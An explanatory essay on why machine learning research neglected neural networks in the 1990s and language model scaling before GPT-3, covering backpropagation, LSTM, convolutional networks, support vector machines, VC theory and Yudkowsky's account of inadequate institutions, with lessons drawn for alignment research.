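# Neural networks in the 1990s and language model scaling before GPT-3: how AI research missed two correct directions, and what that implies for alignment research

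## What it means for a research field to miss a correct direction

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, but from roughly 1995 to 2012 most researchers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data) worked on other methods. The most popular was the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A few groups kept training neural networks, and in 2012 one of these networks, AlexNet, won a large image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

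The other episode concerns language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. By the late 2010s the leading language models were also neural networks, but many researchers thought that enlarging them and training them on more text, with little change of design, would be expensive and unlikely to bring much progress. Few organisations spent heavily on this before 2020, when the company OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. Scaling up then became the main approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, attributes most of the improvement in general-purpose AI up to the start of 2025 to larger models, more data and more computing power in training.

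A researcher with an unpopular idea about making AI safe can cite these two episodes to argue that a field's indifference is weak evidence against an idea. The strength of that argument depends on why the field was indifferent.

### Basic terms

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant (the *bias*), and passes the sum through a simple function f, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, the unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The outputs become inputs to the next layer. In a network that recognises images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces or whole objects, even though no programmer wrote code to detect them.

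The weights and biases are the network's *parameters*. A layer of 100 units that takes a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as input has 78,400 weights and 100 biases, or 78,500 parameters in total.

*Training* sets the values of a network's parameters, which start out roughly random. The program runs the network on some examples, computes the *loss*, which measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this, perhaps millions of times. For a language model, the loss on each piece of text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was one in four and about 0.69 if it was one in two. *Deep learning* is the training of networks with many layers.

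A low loss on the training examples may only mean that the network has memorised them, so researchers keep some examples back for *testing*. In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht describe an arrangement in which the learning method may use only the training data and the community ranks methods by their results on the test data. A shared task with fixed data and a score is called a *benchmark*. *Testbed* is a broader term for any setting in which people can try a method and see whether it works.

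*Compute* can mean either the specialised chips that do the arithmetic or the number of operations they perform, according to the glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). *Scaling* means improving a model by using more parameters, data and compute while keeping its design mostly the same.

*Alignment research* is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment is separate from capability, since a system can be very good at reaching a goal that nobody wanted it to have. Alignment researchers disagree about which approach to take, and an *alignment agenda* is one approach together with a theory of how the work would help.

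### The efficient-market argument

A research direction is a general approach that many projects can share, such as scaling language models. Suppose a student decides that the best direction in her field is one that almost nobody works on. A friend answers that the field is full of clever people who want to make discoveries, and that some of them would already be working on it if it were promising.

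The friend's reasoning comes from finance. In the usual illustration, a $20 bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week must have something wrong with it, because otherwise one of the thousands of people passing through would have picked it up. The blogger Scott Alexander applies the same reasoning to science in *Book Review* (2017). A first-year biology student who thinks her textbook has led her to a Nobel-worthy insight about DNA is almost certainly wrong, or someone else has already had the insight, because thousands of biologists want that prize.

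A field's silence about a direction is evidence against it only if somebody would have spoken up had it been promising. For that to happen, other people must be able to notice the opportunity and have the money, equipment and time to act on it. They must also be rewarded for being right, soon enough for the reward to matter to them. Large stock markets meet these conditions about as well as anything does, because funds hire physicists to hunt for mispriced shares, put more money behind the ones who find them, and learn quickly whether they were right. How much a field's silence should lower the odds on a direction also depends on how often such directions turn out well.

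*Inadequate Equilibria*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), gives the main account of where the reasoning fails. Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher, had a personal stake in the question. He recalls that before 2015 a great deal of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment, and he asks whether he should have inferred from academia's silence on alignment that there was no useful work to do.

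His answer depends on distinguishing three properties that people often confuse. A price is *efficient*, relative to you, if you cannot predict which way it will move on average. A market is *inexploitable* if you cannot profit from what you know, even when prices are plainly wrong. In his example, an investor who thinks a town's houses are overpriced has no way to bet against them, so optimists keep setting the price. A system is *adequate* if it has already made the large, easy gains that people say they want from it. Academic research can be both inexploitable and inadequate, because researchers compete so hard for citations, posts and grants that no easy ones are left, while very valuable work that earns none of these goes undone.

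The housing example applies fairly well to research. A scientist who believes that the fashionable method is overrated cannot bet against it. She can only work on something else, to her own disadvantage, and this does little to change the field's opinion of the method. Because a field has a limited number of researchers, having too many work in one direction also leaves too few for the others.

Yudkowsky sorts the reasons for inadequacy into three groups. In the first, decision-makers gain nothing from deciding well. His example is the Bank of Japan, which he thinks created too little money for years. Investors could see the mistake, but the bank's governors would have risked their reputations by adopting a bold policy and earned no bonus if the country grew richer. In the second, someone has the necessary knowledge but cannot convince the decision-makers, who hear equally confident claims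 from many people and cannot tell which to trust. In the third, a system fails in several places at once, so nobody can improve it by acting alone.

He illustrates this last group with a toy model of academia. In the model, some researcher will take up any project that visibly promises two citations per day of work, and grantmakers will fund whatever brings them enough prestige per dollar. If a project has enormous value but offers little of either, a public-spirited researcher who wants to do it can't find a funder, and a public-spirited funder can't find a qualified researcher. The model also describes how a whole discipline could pass over a good direction that might dominate the field in fifteen years, without anyone in it being foolish.

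Such stories are easy to invent. Yudkowsky warns in the book's fourth chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, that a sloppy reasoner will find inadequacy whether or not it is there. His remedy is to treat each story as a hypothesis with consequences one can check. For example, the United States was slow to respond to an intravenous baby food that was causing liver damage. If the reason were that parents did not care much about their infants, few would have gone to great lengths to get a safer formula, but some drove for hours every month to fetch one from a hospital in another state. A claim that bad incentives held back a research direction should be tested the same way.

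Alexander accepts much of the book's analysis of institutions but objects to Yudkowsky's impatience with people who defer to the majority. Yudkowsky asks what great things such people have achieved. Alexander thinks this is the wrong test, because the benefit of deferring lies in the mistakes one avoids. He compares the book to investment advice that cites Warren Buffett as a reason for everyone to buy stocks. His objection seems right, and it also applies to arguments from the history of AI. Neural networks and language model scaling are, like Buffett, examples chosen because they succeeded, so they don't show how often neglected directions fail.

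The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives a case that is harder for both sides. His own field, theoretical computer science, comes close to meeting the conditions of the efficient-market argument, because it needs no expensive equipment and has plenty of well-defined problems that even a complete outsider can get credit for solving. Yet it took outsiders to develop quantum computing, although the field had laid some of the foundations. Aaronson wonders whether his colleagues value mathematical virtuosity above simple ideas. One of his readers suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the invention needed mathematics physicists happened to know better. If the reader is right, the field failed to notice the idea, and better incentives would not have fixed that.

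Yudkowsky also argues that picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than making an original contribution. Neural networks and scaling both had expert advocates while they were unpopular, so a funder didn't need to invent anything, only to have some way of telling these advocates from the advocates of other approaches.

### Errors at the time and errors in hindsight

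To judge a research field fairly, we have to separate an *error at the time*, a choice that was wrong on the evidence then available, from an *error in hindsight*, a choice that only later evidence showed to be wrong. Turning down a lottery ticket that goes on to win is an error only in hindsight. A direction is *neglected* if it receives far less work than its prospects justify on the evidence of the time, so neglect is an error at the time. When it is unclear whether that evidence justified much more work, "little worked on" is the safer phrase.

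Charles Babbage's analytical engine, an 1837 design for a programmable computer, was a correct idea, but an engineer in the 1840s may have judged well in not spending a career on it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) recounts that Babbage never built the machine, partly because he had trouble making parts with the necessary precision, and that others had to rediscover its main ideas a century later. Hooker quotes a line from a television comedy that being too early is often the same as being wrong. That fairly describes what happens to the inventor, but it doesn't help us judge whether the people who stayed away were at fault.

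The distinction also means that a surprise counts against the efficient-market argument only if the field made an error at the time. An efficient price can jump when news arrives, even if the old price was reasonable. Likewise, if the results of 2012 were real news, the field may have been weighing its evidence properly in 2000, when neural networks had low standing.

For each episode, three questions matter: what evidence a researcher could have read or produced at the time, who had the means to act on it, and what else the same effort could have achieved. A professor with two students and a desktop computer could not do what a large company could, and if only the company could have acted, any mistake was the company's. Work on the right direction ten years early might have produced only a few more small demonstrations while taking effort away from work that was succeeding. Other unpopular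 directions may have looked just as good, and a rule that led people to back neural networks would have led them to back those as well. Answers to the third question will stay rough because, as Hooker says of hardware, it is hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded under different conditions when there are so few cases to learn from.

### Four causes and their traces

Four kinds of cause could lead a field to put little work into a direction that later succeeds, and each should leave different evidence in the historical record.

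- Missing compute or data: results improve when faster machines or larger datasets arrive, with little change in the method itself.
- Missing testbeds: supporters and sceptics argue from principle or taste, and opinion moves quickly once there is a trial that both accept.
- Misread evidence: published results already favoured the direction, or left the question open, and researchers concluded that it was a dead end.
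- Incentives: people think the direction promising and work on something else, because papers, grants and jobs lie elsewhere.

A lack of compute is the explanation that blames researchers least, since it usually makes their choice an error in hindsight at most. Hooker favours it for neural networks and argues that most of the necessary algorithms existed decades before suitable hardware. Researchers are harder to excuse if somebody could have afforded the machines and did not buy them. The same doubt applies to a missing testbed, because people can build testbeds. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning that began to lift only after striking results on a benchmark the community understood. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks.

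Misread evidence is harder to identify, because the evidence depends on what people have been working on. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) describes how this becomes a loop. Once a class of models becomes popular, more people tune it and adapt it to new tasks, its results improve, and the field takes the improvement as proof that the models were better all along. People have spent less time improving the unpopular methods it is compared with. The scores can also be noisy. *Position* (2026), a paper on how machine learning researchers judge ideas, cites findings that the random numbers used to start a training run can affect results more than the gain a paper reports.

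The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Koch and Peterson's argument that when only record accuracy earns a high-status publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". These incentives can also favor neural networks. Koch and Peterson observe that support vector machines and several other approaches faded rapidly after deep learning took off around 2014, which they attribute partly to benchmarks that suit models whose scores rise reliably with scale.

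## Neural networks from 1986 to 1998: what they could do and why they were hard to train

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book proving that networks with only one layer of trainable weights cannot learn certain simple tasks. Nobody then had a convincing way to train networks with more layers, and many researchers left the field.

Interest revived when *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a simple procedure for training *hidden units*. These units lie between the input and the output, and the task does not specify their correct values. In one test, a network learned to tell whether a row of six on/off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input carries any information about symmetry, so a network cannot solve the task by adding up the evidence from each input separately. A network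 with two hidden units learned it after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Another network learned 100 of the 104 facts in two family trees, such as who was whose aunt, and then got the other four right. Some of its hidden units came to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, although the input identified each person only by a separate unit.

Several people invented the procedure, called *backpropagation*. David Parker and Yann LeCun found versions of it independently. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces the basic idea to control theory in the early 1960s.

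### Backpropagation, step by step

Training a network requires knowing how a slight increase in each weight would change the error. The rate of change for one weight is the error's *derivative* with respect to that weight, and all the derivatives together form the *gradient*. Measuring them by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take 18,000 runs for each small improvement to a network with 18,000 weights. Backpropagation computes all of them in one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

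In an example network, the inputs feed some hidden units, which feed one output unit. Each unit passes its weighted sum s through the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that rises from 0 to 1. The curve's slope is y(1 − y) where its height is y.

1. Run the network forward. Suppose that one hidden unit outputs h = 0.5, that its weight to the output unit is v = 1, and that the final output is y = 0.8 when the right answer is d = 1. The error is E = ½(y − d)² = 0.02.
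2. Start back from the output. E changes with y at the rate y − d = −0.2. Multiplying by the sigmoid's slope there, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, gives the output unit's error signal, −0.032.
3. The derivative for v is this signal times what came through the connection: −0.032 × 0.5 = −0.016.
4. Send the signal back to the hidden unit by multiplying it by v and by the hidden unit's own slope, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The result is −0.008. With several output units, add up what comes back from each.
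5. For a weight that connects an input of 1 to this hidden unit, the derivative is −0.008 × 1 = −0.008.
6. Move every weight against its derivative, by an amount proportional to a small constant called the *learning rate*. Both derivatives here are negative, so both weights go up.

A network with more layers repeats step 4 once for each extra layer.

### Convolutional networks

Backpropagation does not specify how to connect the units. If every unit in an image network takes input from every pixel, the network has so many weights that it can memorise a few thousand examples. A *convolutional network* has far fewer weights because its design builds in some knowledge of images. Useful features such as edges are local, so each unit takes input only from a small patch. The same features are worth detecting everywhere in the image, so a group of units shares one set of weights. The group acts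 as a small filter that slides across the image, and its outputs form a *feature map*.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), from AT&T Bell Laboratories, used this design to read postcode digits from real envelopes. The first layer had four feature maps of 24 by 24 units. Each unit took input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and shared its 25 weights and one bias with the rest of its map, so the layer had 4 × 26 = 104 parameters. With separate weights and biases for every unit, it would have had almost 60,000. The next layer averaged blocks of four neighbouring units, which made the exact position of a pen stroke matter less. Twelve more feature maps, another averaging layer and ten output units followed. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 parameters.

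Training on 9,840 digits took three days on a workstation, and the network then misread 3.4% of 2,707 test digits. About half of these errors came from preprocessing software that had separated the digits badly, and another quarter came from wrong labels. When allowed to reject doubtful cases, the network had to reject 9% of the handwritten digits to lower its error rate to 1%. The team set the rejection thresholds on the test digits themselves, which makes this figure look better than it should. They also noted that backpropagation had scaled to this task far better than results on small artificial problems would suggest.

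### What worked

The best-known demonstration of the 1980s was NETtalk, a network trained to turn letters into speech sounds. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes a version with 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights, which took seven letters at a time as input and output a sound for the middle one. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech, it got 95% of the sounds right, and 78% on the next 439 words, which it had not seen. Using 120 hidden units instead of none raised the best accuracy on the thousand most common English words from 82% to 98%. The 120-unit network got 77% right on a dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90% after five training passes through the dictionary. NETtalk was a research demonstration, and a commercial product, DECtalk, already did the same job with a pronunciation table and hand-written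 rules.

Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, used a small neural network to steer a van. The network took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and chose a steering direction. He trained it on simulated roads, and it could then follow real ones under certain conditions. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* later replaced the simulator with a human driver. The network trained on the driver's steering for under five minutes and could then take over, on unpaved single-lane roads as well as multilane ones. It had only 960 inputs and 3,994 weights, according to Waibel's lecture *ALVINN*.

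*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network estimated each side's chances from the board position. After every move, training shifted that estimate towards its estimate for the next position, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. TD-Gammon came to play at about the level of the best humans, and IBM, where Tesauro worked, kept the trained weights as a trade secret. But similar methods had only limited success on other problems, and some researchers suspected that TD-Gammon owed its success more to the nature of backgammon than to the learning method.

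Cheque reading is the strongest case, because banks paid for it and had a clear standard. A machine was worth buying if it read at least half the cheques with under 1% errors and passed the rest to human clerks. The AT&T system used a convolutional network, LeNet-5, to recognise the characters, and other trainable modules to find the amount and rule out impossible readings. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, LeCun and colleagues report 82% read correctly, 1% misread and 17% refused. The previous system had read 68% at the same error rate. In an independent test in 1995, systems integrators found the AT&T system better than the other commercial readers, and from June 1996 NCR installed it in American banks.

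The number of cheques the system read is less clear. The 1998 paper gives the volume as millions a day in some passages and millions a month in another, and Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio's *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* also gives the monthly figure. LeCun has since estimated that the system was reading more than a tenth of all US cheques by around 2000. Even at the lower volume, a neural network was doing routine commercial work while the field's interest was moving elsewhere.

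### The vanishing gradient

None of these networks had many layers, and there was a mathematical reason to be cautious about adding more. In step 4 of the example, the error signal shrank to a quarter of its size going back through one layer. The sigmoid's slope, y(1 − y), is at most 0.25, when y = 0.5. Most units have a smaller slope, and one with an output of 0.9 has a slope of only 0.09. If the weights are near one, each layer therefore multiplies the signal by at most about 0.25, and ten layers multiply it by at most about 0.25¹⁰, or one millionth. The layers nearest the input then hardly learn.

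Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, which studied *recurrent networks*. These read a sequence one item at a time and feed their earlier outputs back in as inputs. Backpropagation treats each time step as a layer, so a sequence of 100 items becomes a network 100 layers deep. The obvious remedies fail. Weights above four could in principle make up for the slope, but large weights push units towards 0 or 1, where the curve is almost flat. A higher learning rate enlarges the effects of recent and distant inputs equally, so recent inputs still dominate. And if the factor at each step is greater than one, the signal grows exponentially and training becomes unstable.

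*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed that training is hard for a reason beyond the choice of curve. Suppose a network must remember one bit, yes or no, while irrelevant inputs keep arriving. To hold the bit safely, its internal state has to return to one of two resting values after each disturbance. But a state that recovers from small disturbances also loses the effect of small changes to the original input, which is what the gradient measures. Such a network can therefore store information robustly or learn efficiently what to store, but not both. In the paper's experiments, even a single unit with one bit to remember usually failed to learn once the sequences grew long.

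Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, answered with a new kind of unit. The core of an LSTM (long short-term memory) unit is a cell whose contents at time t are

s(t) = s(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t).

The old contents carry over with a weight of exactly 1 and no sigmoid, so each step back in time multiplies the error signal by 1, and the signal stays the same size even after a thousand steps. The new material g(t) enters through an *input gate* i(t), a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to compute. A gate value near 0 keeps irrelevant inputs from changing the memory. A similar *output gate* controls when the contents affect the rest of the network.

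LSTM did much better on tasks designed to expose the vanishing gradient problem. Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* compares methods on sequences whose last symbol repeats the first. With 100 steps in between, ordinary backpropagation through time never succeeded, even after five million training sequences, while LSTM always did, after about 5,000. On a harder task, LSTM bridged a gap of 1,000 steps.

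These were artificial tasks, however, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had found that many earlier test problems for long memory were so easy that guessing weights at random solved them faster than the methods proposed for them. LSTM also addressed depth across time steps, and did not help an ordinary network with ten layers between an image and its label. The appendix to the 1998 cheque-reading paper gave part of a remedy for such networks. It recommended a symmetrical S-curve scaled so that signals keep roughly their size, and random starting weights whose range depends on how many inputs a unit has.

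### The complaints of the time

Critics often objected that training could get stuck in a *local minimum*, a setting of the weights that every small change makes worse, although a much better setting exists elsewhere. Minsky and Oliver Selfridge had raised this worry in 1961, and nobody could prove it wrong. But it mattered least of all the complaints, and from 1986 on, anyone who gave up on neural networks because of it was ignoring published evidence. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that year that their networks very rarely got stuck in poor minima, and only when they had barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few connections opened ways around the barriers to better settings. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained many networks from different random starts and ended with quite different weights that worked about equally well. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues wrote that local minima were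 not a major problem in practice, though they called the reason something of a theoretical mystery. Experience with far larger networks has since supported their view.

The complaint about tuning was fair, because a researcher had to choose the number of layers and units, the pattern of connections, the range of starting weights and the learning rate with little theory to help. Know-how about these settings stayed within a few groups. In Hochreiter's comparison, one standard method for recurrent networks, tested at a gap of only four steps, succeeded in 78% of trials with a learning rate of 1 and in 22% with a learning rate of 10. Two laboratories could therefore try the same method and honestly report opposite results, which probably explains much of the complaint that others could not reproduce neural network successes.

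Training was also slow, which limited what people tried. Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave NETtalk a seven-letter window partly because their computer could train such a network in a few days. When they widened it to eleven letters, accuracy on the common words rose from 95% to 97.5%. Today a laptop can train a close relative of the 1989 digit reader in about 90 seconds. Some of the slowness was avoidable even then. LeCun and colleagues argued that updating the weights after each example was much faster on large, repetitive datasets, and that the elaborate second-derivative methods many authors recommended were impractical for large networks.

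### What a fair observer could have known in 1998

By 1998 there was good evidence for neural networks on tasks with raw, noisy input and plentiful labelled examples. Convolutional networks had beaten every other method in AT&T's own comparison on handwritten digits, and the cheque reader had passed a commercial test that its makers did not set. Size also seemed to help, since LeCun and colleagues listed a bigger network with more training data first among the reasons the cheque reader had improved. They predicted that recognition systems would increasingly rely on learning as data grew and computers became faster.

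But the same paper also reports that, for handwriting entered with a pen on a screen, larger networks did not necessarily do better and took considerably longer to train. The observer would also have noticed that the digits and letters were small images with few categories, and that experts had designed the network for the task. Nobody had shown that a deep network could learn to recognise ordinary photographs, and the vanishing gradient was a good reason to doubt it. Nor had anyone shown that LSTM worked well outside artificial problems.

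This record justified continued work on neural networks, but it did not show that they would overtake every other method. It also justified taking critics' practical complaints more seriously than their theoretical one about local minima. A researcher who wanted a method with fewer settings to choose and the same answer on every run could reasonably consider the support vector machine.

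## Why kernel methods displaced neural networks, 1992 to 2005

Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs produced both the cheque reader and the support vector machine. The group employed Yann LeCun, who designed its convolutional networks, and Vladimir Vapnik, who had worked on the mathematics of learning since the 1960s. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, remembers the group as stimulating and competitive. In 1989 she had compared neural networks with *kernel methods*, which judge a new example by its similarity to known ones. By her account, the support vector machine was really invented when her colleague Bernhard Boser decided to program one of Vapnik's algorithms.

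*A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) described the method for classes that a boundary can separate perfectly. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended it to classes that overlap.

### The widest gap

Each example is a point x with a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A linear classifier computes w·x + b, where the *dot product* w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and assigns the class by the sign of the result. Its boundary is the set of points where the result is zero, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. If one boundary separates the classes, infinitely many usually do, and the SVM picks the one farthest from the nearest examples.

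Multiplying w and b by the same number doesn't move the boundary, so we can scale them to make the result exactly +1 for the nearest examples on one side and −1 for the nearest on the other. The gap between the classes, called the *margin*, is then 2/|w| wide, where |w| is the length of w, so the shortest w gives the widest margin.

Real data rarely separate cleanly, and a single odd example near the boundary can shift it a long way. Cortes and Vapnik gave each example an allowance ξ for falling short, and charged for it. In the form that became standard, the problem is to

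minimise ½|w|² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ), subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i.

An example outside the gap and on the correct side needs no allowance. A correctly classified example inside the gap needs an allowance of up to 1, and a misclassified example needs more than 1. The user chooses the penalty C, and a higher value gives fewer training errors but a narrower gap.

The best w is a weighted sum of training examples, and most of the weights are zero. The examples with non-zero weights are the *support vectors*, which lie on the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of that edge. Deleting all the other examples and retraining would give the same boundary.

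### The kernel trick for a degree-two polynomial

Suppose the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other. No straight line separates them. But we can compute new features from the old ones, replacing each point (x₁, x₂) with

Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²).

The first class is now at (1, √2, 1) and the second at (1, −√2, 1), and a plane between them separates the classes with a gap of 2√2. In the original two dimensions, that plane corresponds to a nonlinear boundary.

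The number of such features soon becomes enormous. For images of 16 by 16 pixels and products of four pixels at a time, Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, counts 183,181,376. The trick is that an SVM never needs the features themselves. Training and classification use only dot products between pairs of examples, and these have a short cut:

Φ(x)·Φ(z) = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂² = (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = (x·z)².

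For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), multiplying their matching quadratic features and adding the results gives 9 + 12 + 4 = 25, the same as squaring the dot product, 5² = 25. The function K(x, z) = (x·z)² is called the *kernel*. If the power is four instead of two, comparing two 256-pixel images takes 256 multiplications, a sum and a power instead of 183 million products.

In the four-point example, every point is a support vector with a weight of ⅛. If s₁ and s₂ are the points of the first class and s₃ and s₄ those of the second, the classifier is

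⅛[(x·s₁)² + (x·s₂)² − (x·s₃)² − (x·s₄)²],

which simplifies to x₁x₂. This is positive for the first class and negative for the second. Other kernels correspond to other features, and one popular kernel, the Gaussian, corresponds to infinitely many.

### One best solution

The term ½|w|² is shaped like a bowl, and the penalty adds only a constant slope, so the cost never bulges upwards between two points. Each constraint cuts off part of the space along a flat surface, so the permitted region has no dents. If A and B are permitted settings and B has the lower cost, every setting on the straight line between them is also permitted and has a lower cost than A. A small step from A towards B therefore lowers the cost, so training cannot get stuck at A. Mathematicians call such a problem *convex*. The best w is also unique, because if two different ones tied, the cost halfway between them would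 be lower.

A neural network's loss is not convex. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the network's weights but not its outputs. Halfway between the two sets of weights, the two units are identical, and the loss is usually higher.

Boser and colleagues presented the uniqueness of the solution as an important advantage over methods whose result depends on starting conditions or on settings that are hard to control. A neural network, for example, could succeed with one learning rate and fail with another. Training was also quick, taking under five minutes of computing for each digit's boundary, whereas the postal digit network of 1989 had trained for three days, though not on identical data. The user still had to choose C and the kernel, but the choice often mattered little. Cortes and Vapnik trained on 7,300 postal digits and tested on 2,000. They reported an error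 of 4.7% with a degree-two kernel and between 4.2% and 4.4% with degrees three to seven.

LeNet1, an early convolutional network built for digits, misread 5.1% of the same set, and the best ordinary network with one hidden layer misread 6.6%. Cortes and Vapnik had centred, straightened and smoothed the images first, which helped the SVM. On a larger set, with 60,000 training digits and no such preparation, the SVM's error was 1.1%. The researchers who ran that comparison called this remarkable, since the SVM used no knowledge of image layout and would have done as well if every image's pixels had been scrambled in the same way.

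Researchers switched to SVMs partly because a newcomer could get a good result on a new problem and a colleague could reproduce it. Accuracy alone does not explain the switch, since AT&T's convolutional networks had the better results on digits by 1998. SVMs could also be, in Burges's words, "abysmally slow" in use, because the program compares each new input with every support vector, and the classifier for the larger set had about 1,800 of these per digit.

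### The theoretical case

SVMs also came with a theory of *overfitting*, which is when a model memorises training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. The theory measures a model's capacity by its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension, h, is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the model can label them in every possible way by changing its parameters. A straight line can split three points in a triangle in all eight ways, but it cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen, so lines in a plane have h = 3. Linear boundaries in n dimensions have h = n + 1.

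If a model has l training examples drawn at random from the same source as the future ones, then with probability 1 − η

future error ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / l].

This holds for any source of data. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.25 for h = 100 and about 0.63 for h = 1,000. Vapnik had already presented the idea in 1991 at NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), the field's leading conference. His paper, *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, described *structural risk minimisation*, the principle of choosing the class of models for which the sum on the right is smallest, instead of only lowering the training error.

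The 1992 SVM paper opens by stating that a classifier with many adjustable parameters, and therefore large capacity, will probably learn its training set perfectly but generalise poorly. One could easily go from this to the stricter rule that a model with more parameters than examples must overfit, which seemed to rule out large neural networks.

### Where the inference fails

The bound is only an upper limit on the error. With 10,000 examples, the square-root term passes 1 once the VC dimension h exceeds about 3,700, and the bound then no longer rules out any error rate. A model may still work well when its bound is uninformative. Burges pointed this out in 1998 with the example of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Its VC dimension is infinite, yet it often performs well.

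The number of parameters does not determine capacity either. Burges describes a classifier whose only parameter is the frequency of a sine wave. Its VC dimension is infinite, because a sine wave of suitably high frequency can label any number of suitably placed points in any way.

The SVM itself was evidence that a model with far more parameters than training examples need not overfit. With a degree-seven kernel, the postal digit classifier had about 16 trillion features (Cortes and Vapnik's rough estimate was even higher) and 7,300 training examples, yet it showed no sign of overfitting. The SVM's inventors attributed this to the margin, because limiting the length of the weight vector can bring the capacity far below the number of features. Burges thought the case for this explanation was strong, but he called the arguments plausible rather than conclusive and wrote that no theory guaranteed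 good accuracy for SVMs. If the size of the weights could matter more than their number, a large neural network might also have less capacity than its parameter count suggested.

A careful reader of the SVM papers could therefore have rejected the rule in the 1990s, and treating it as established was an error even then. An undated handout by Vapnik even lists neural networks alongside SVMs among the 1990s methods that can generalise in high dimensions. But rejecting the rule did not prove that large networks would generalise, and the worry behind it had a basis in experience. LeCun, quoted in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning*, recalls networks with many parameters that learned the training set perfectly and then overfitted.

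Clear evidence about large networks came much later. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on 50,000 small photographs, each belonging to one of ten categories. The network could memorise random labels for all of them, so it had ample capacity to overfit. When trained on the true labels, it also fitted every training example, but it still classified more than 85% of new photographs correctly.

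In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2019) named a related pattern *double descent*. As a model grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, as the older theory predicts. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every training example, then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. At the peak, hardly any setting of the parameters fits the data, and the model's predictions may swing wildly between the training examples. A larger model has many settings that fit, and training tends to find one that gives smooth predictions. Belkin and colleagues found the same curve in models closely related to kernel methods.

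The pattern is less puzzling now. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that double descent and the success of oversized models are not unique to neural networks. On his account, a very flexible model generalises if it is also biased towards simple solutions, and bounds that account for this bias, some of them decades old in outline, can be informative even for very large networks. Such bounds explain how good generalisation is possible, but not fully why training a given network in a given way produces that bias.

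### The bets of 1995

In 1995, Jackel and Vapnik co-authored *Learning Algorithms For Classification* with Le Cun and others, which compared methods for reading digits. The same year, they made two bets about neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of backpropagation, gives the terms and shows the original document in his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*.

Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand in theory, with conditions and bounds, why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, though he would still win if he found the explanation himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

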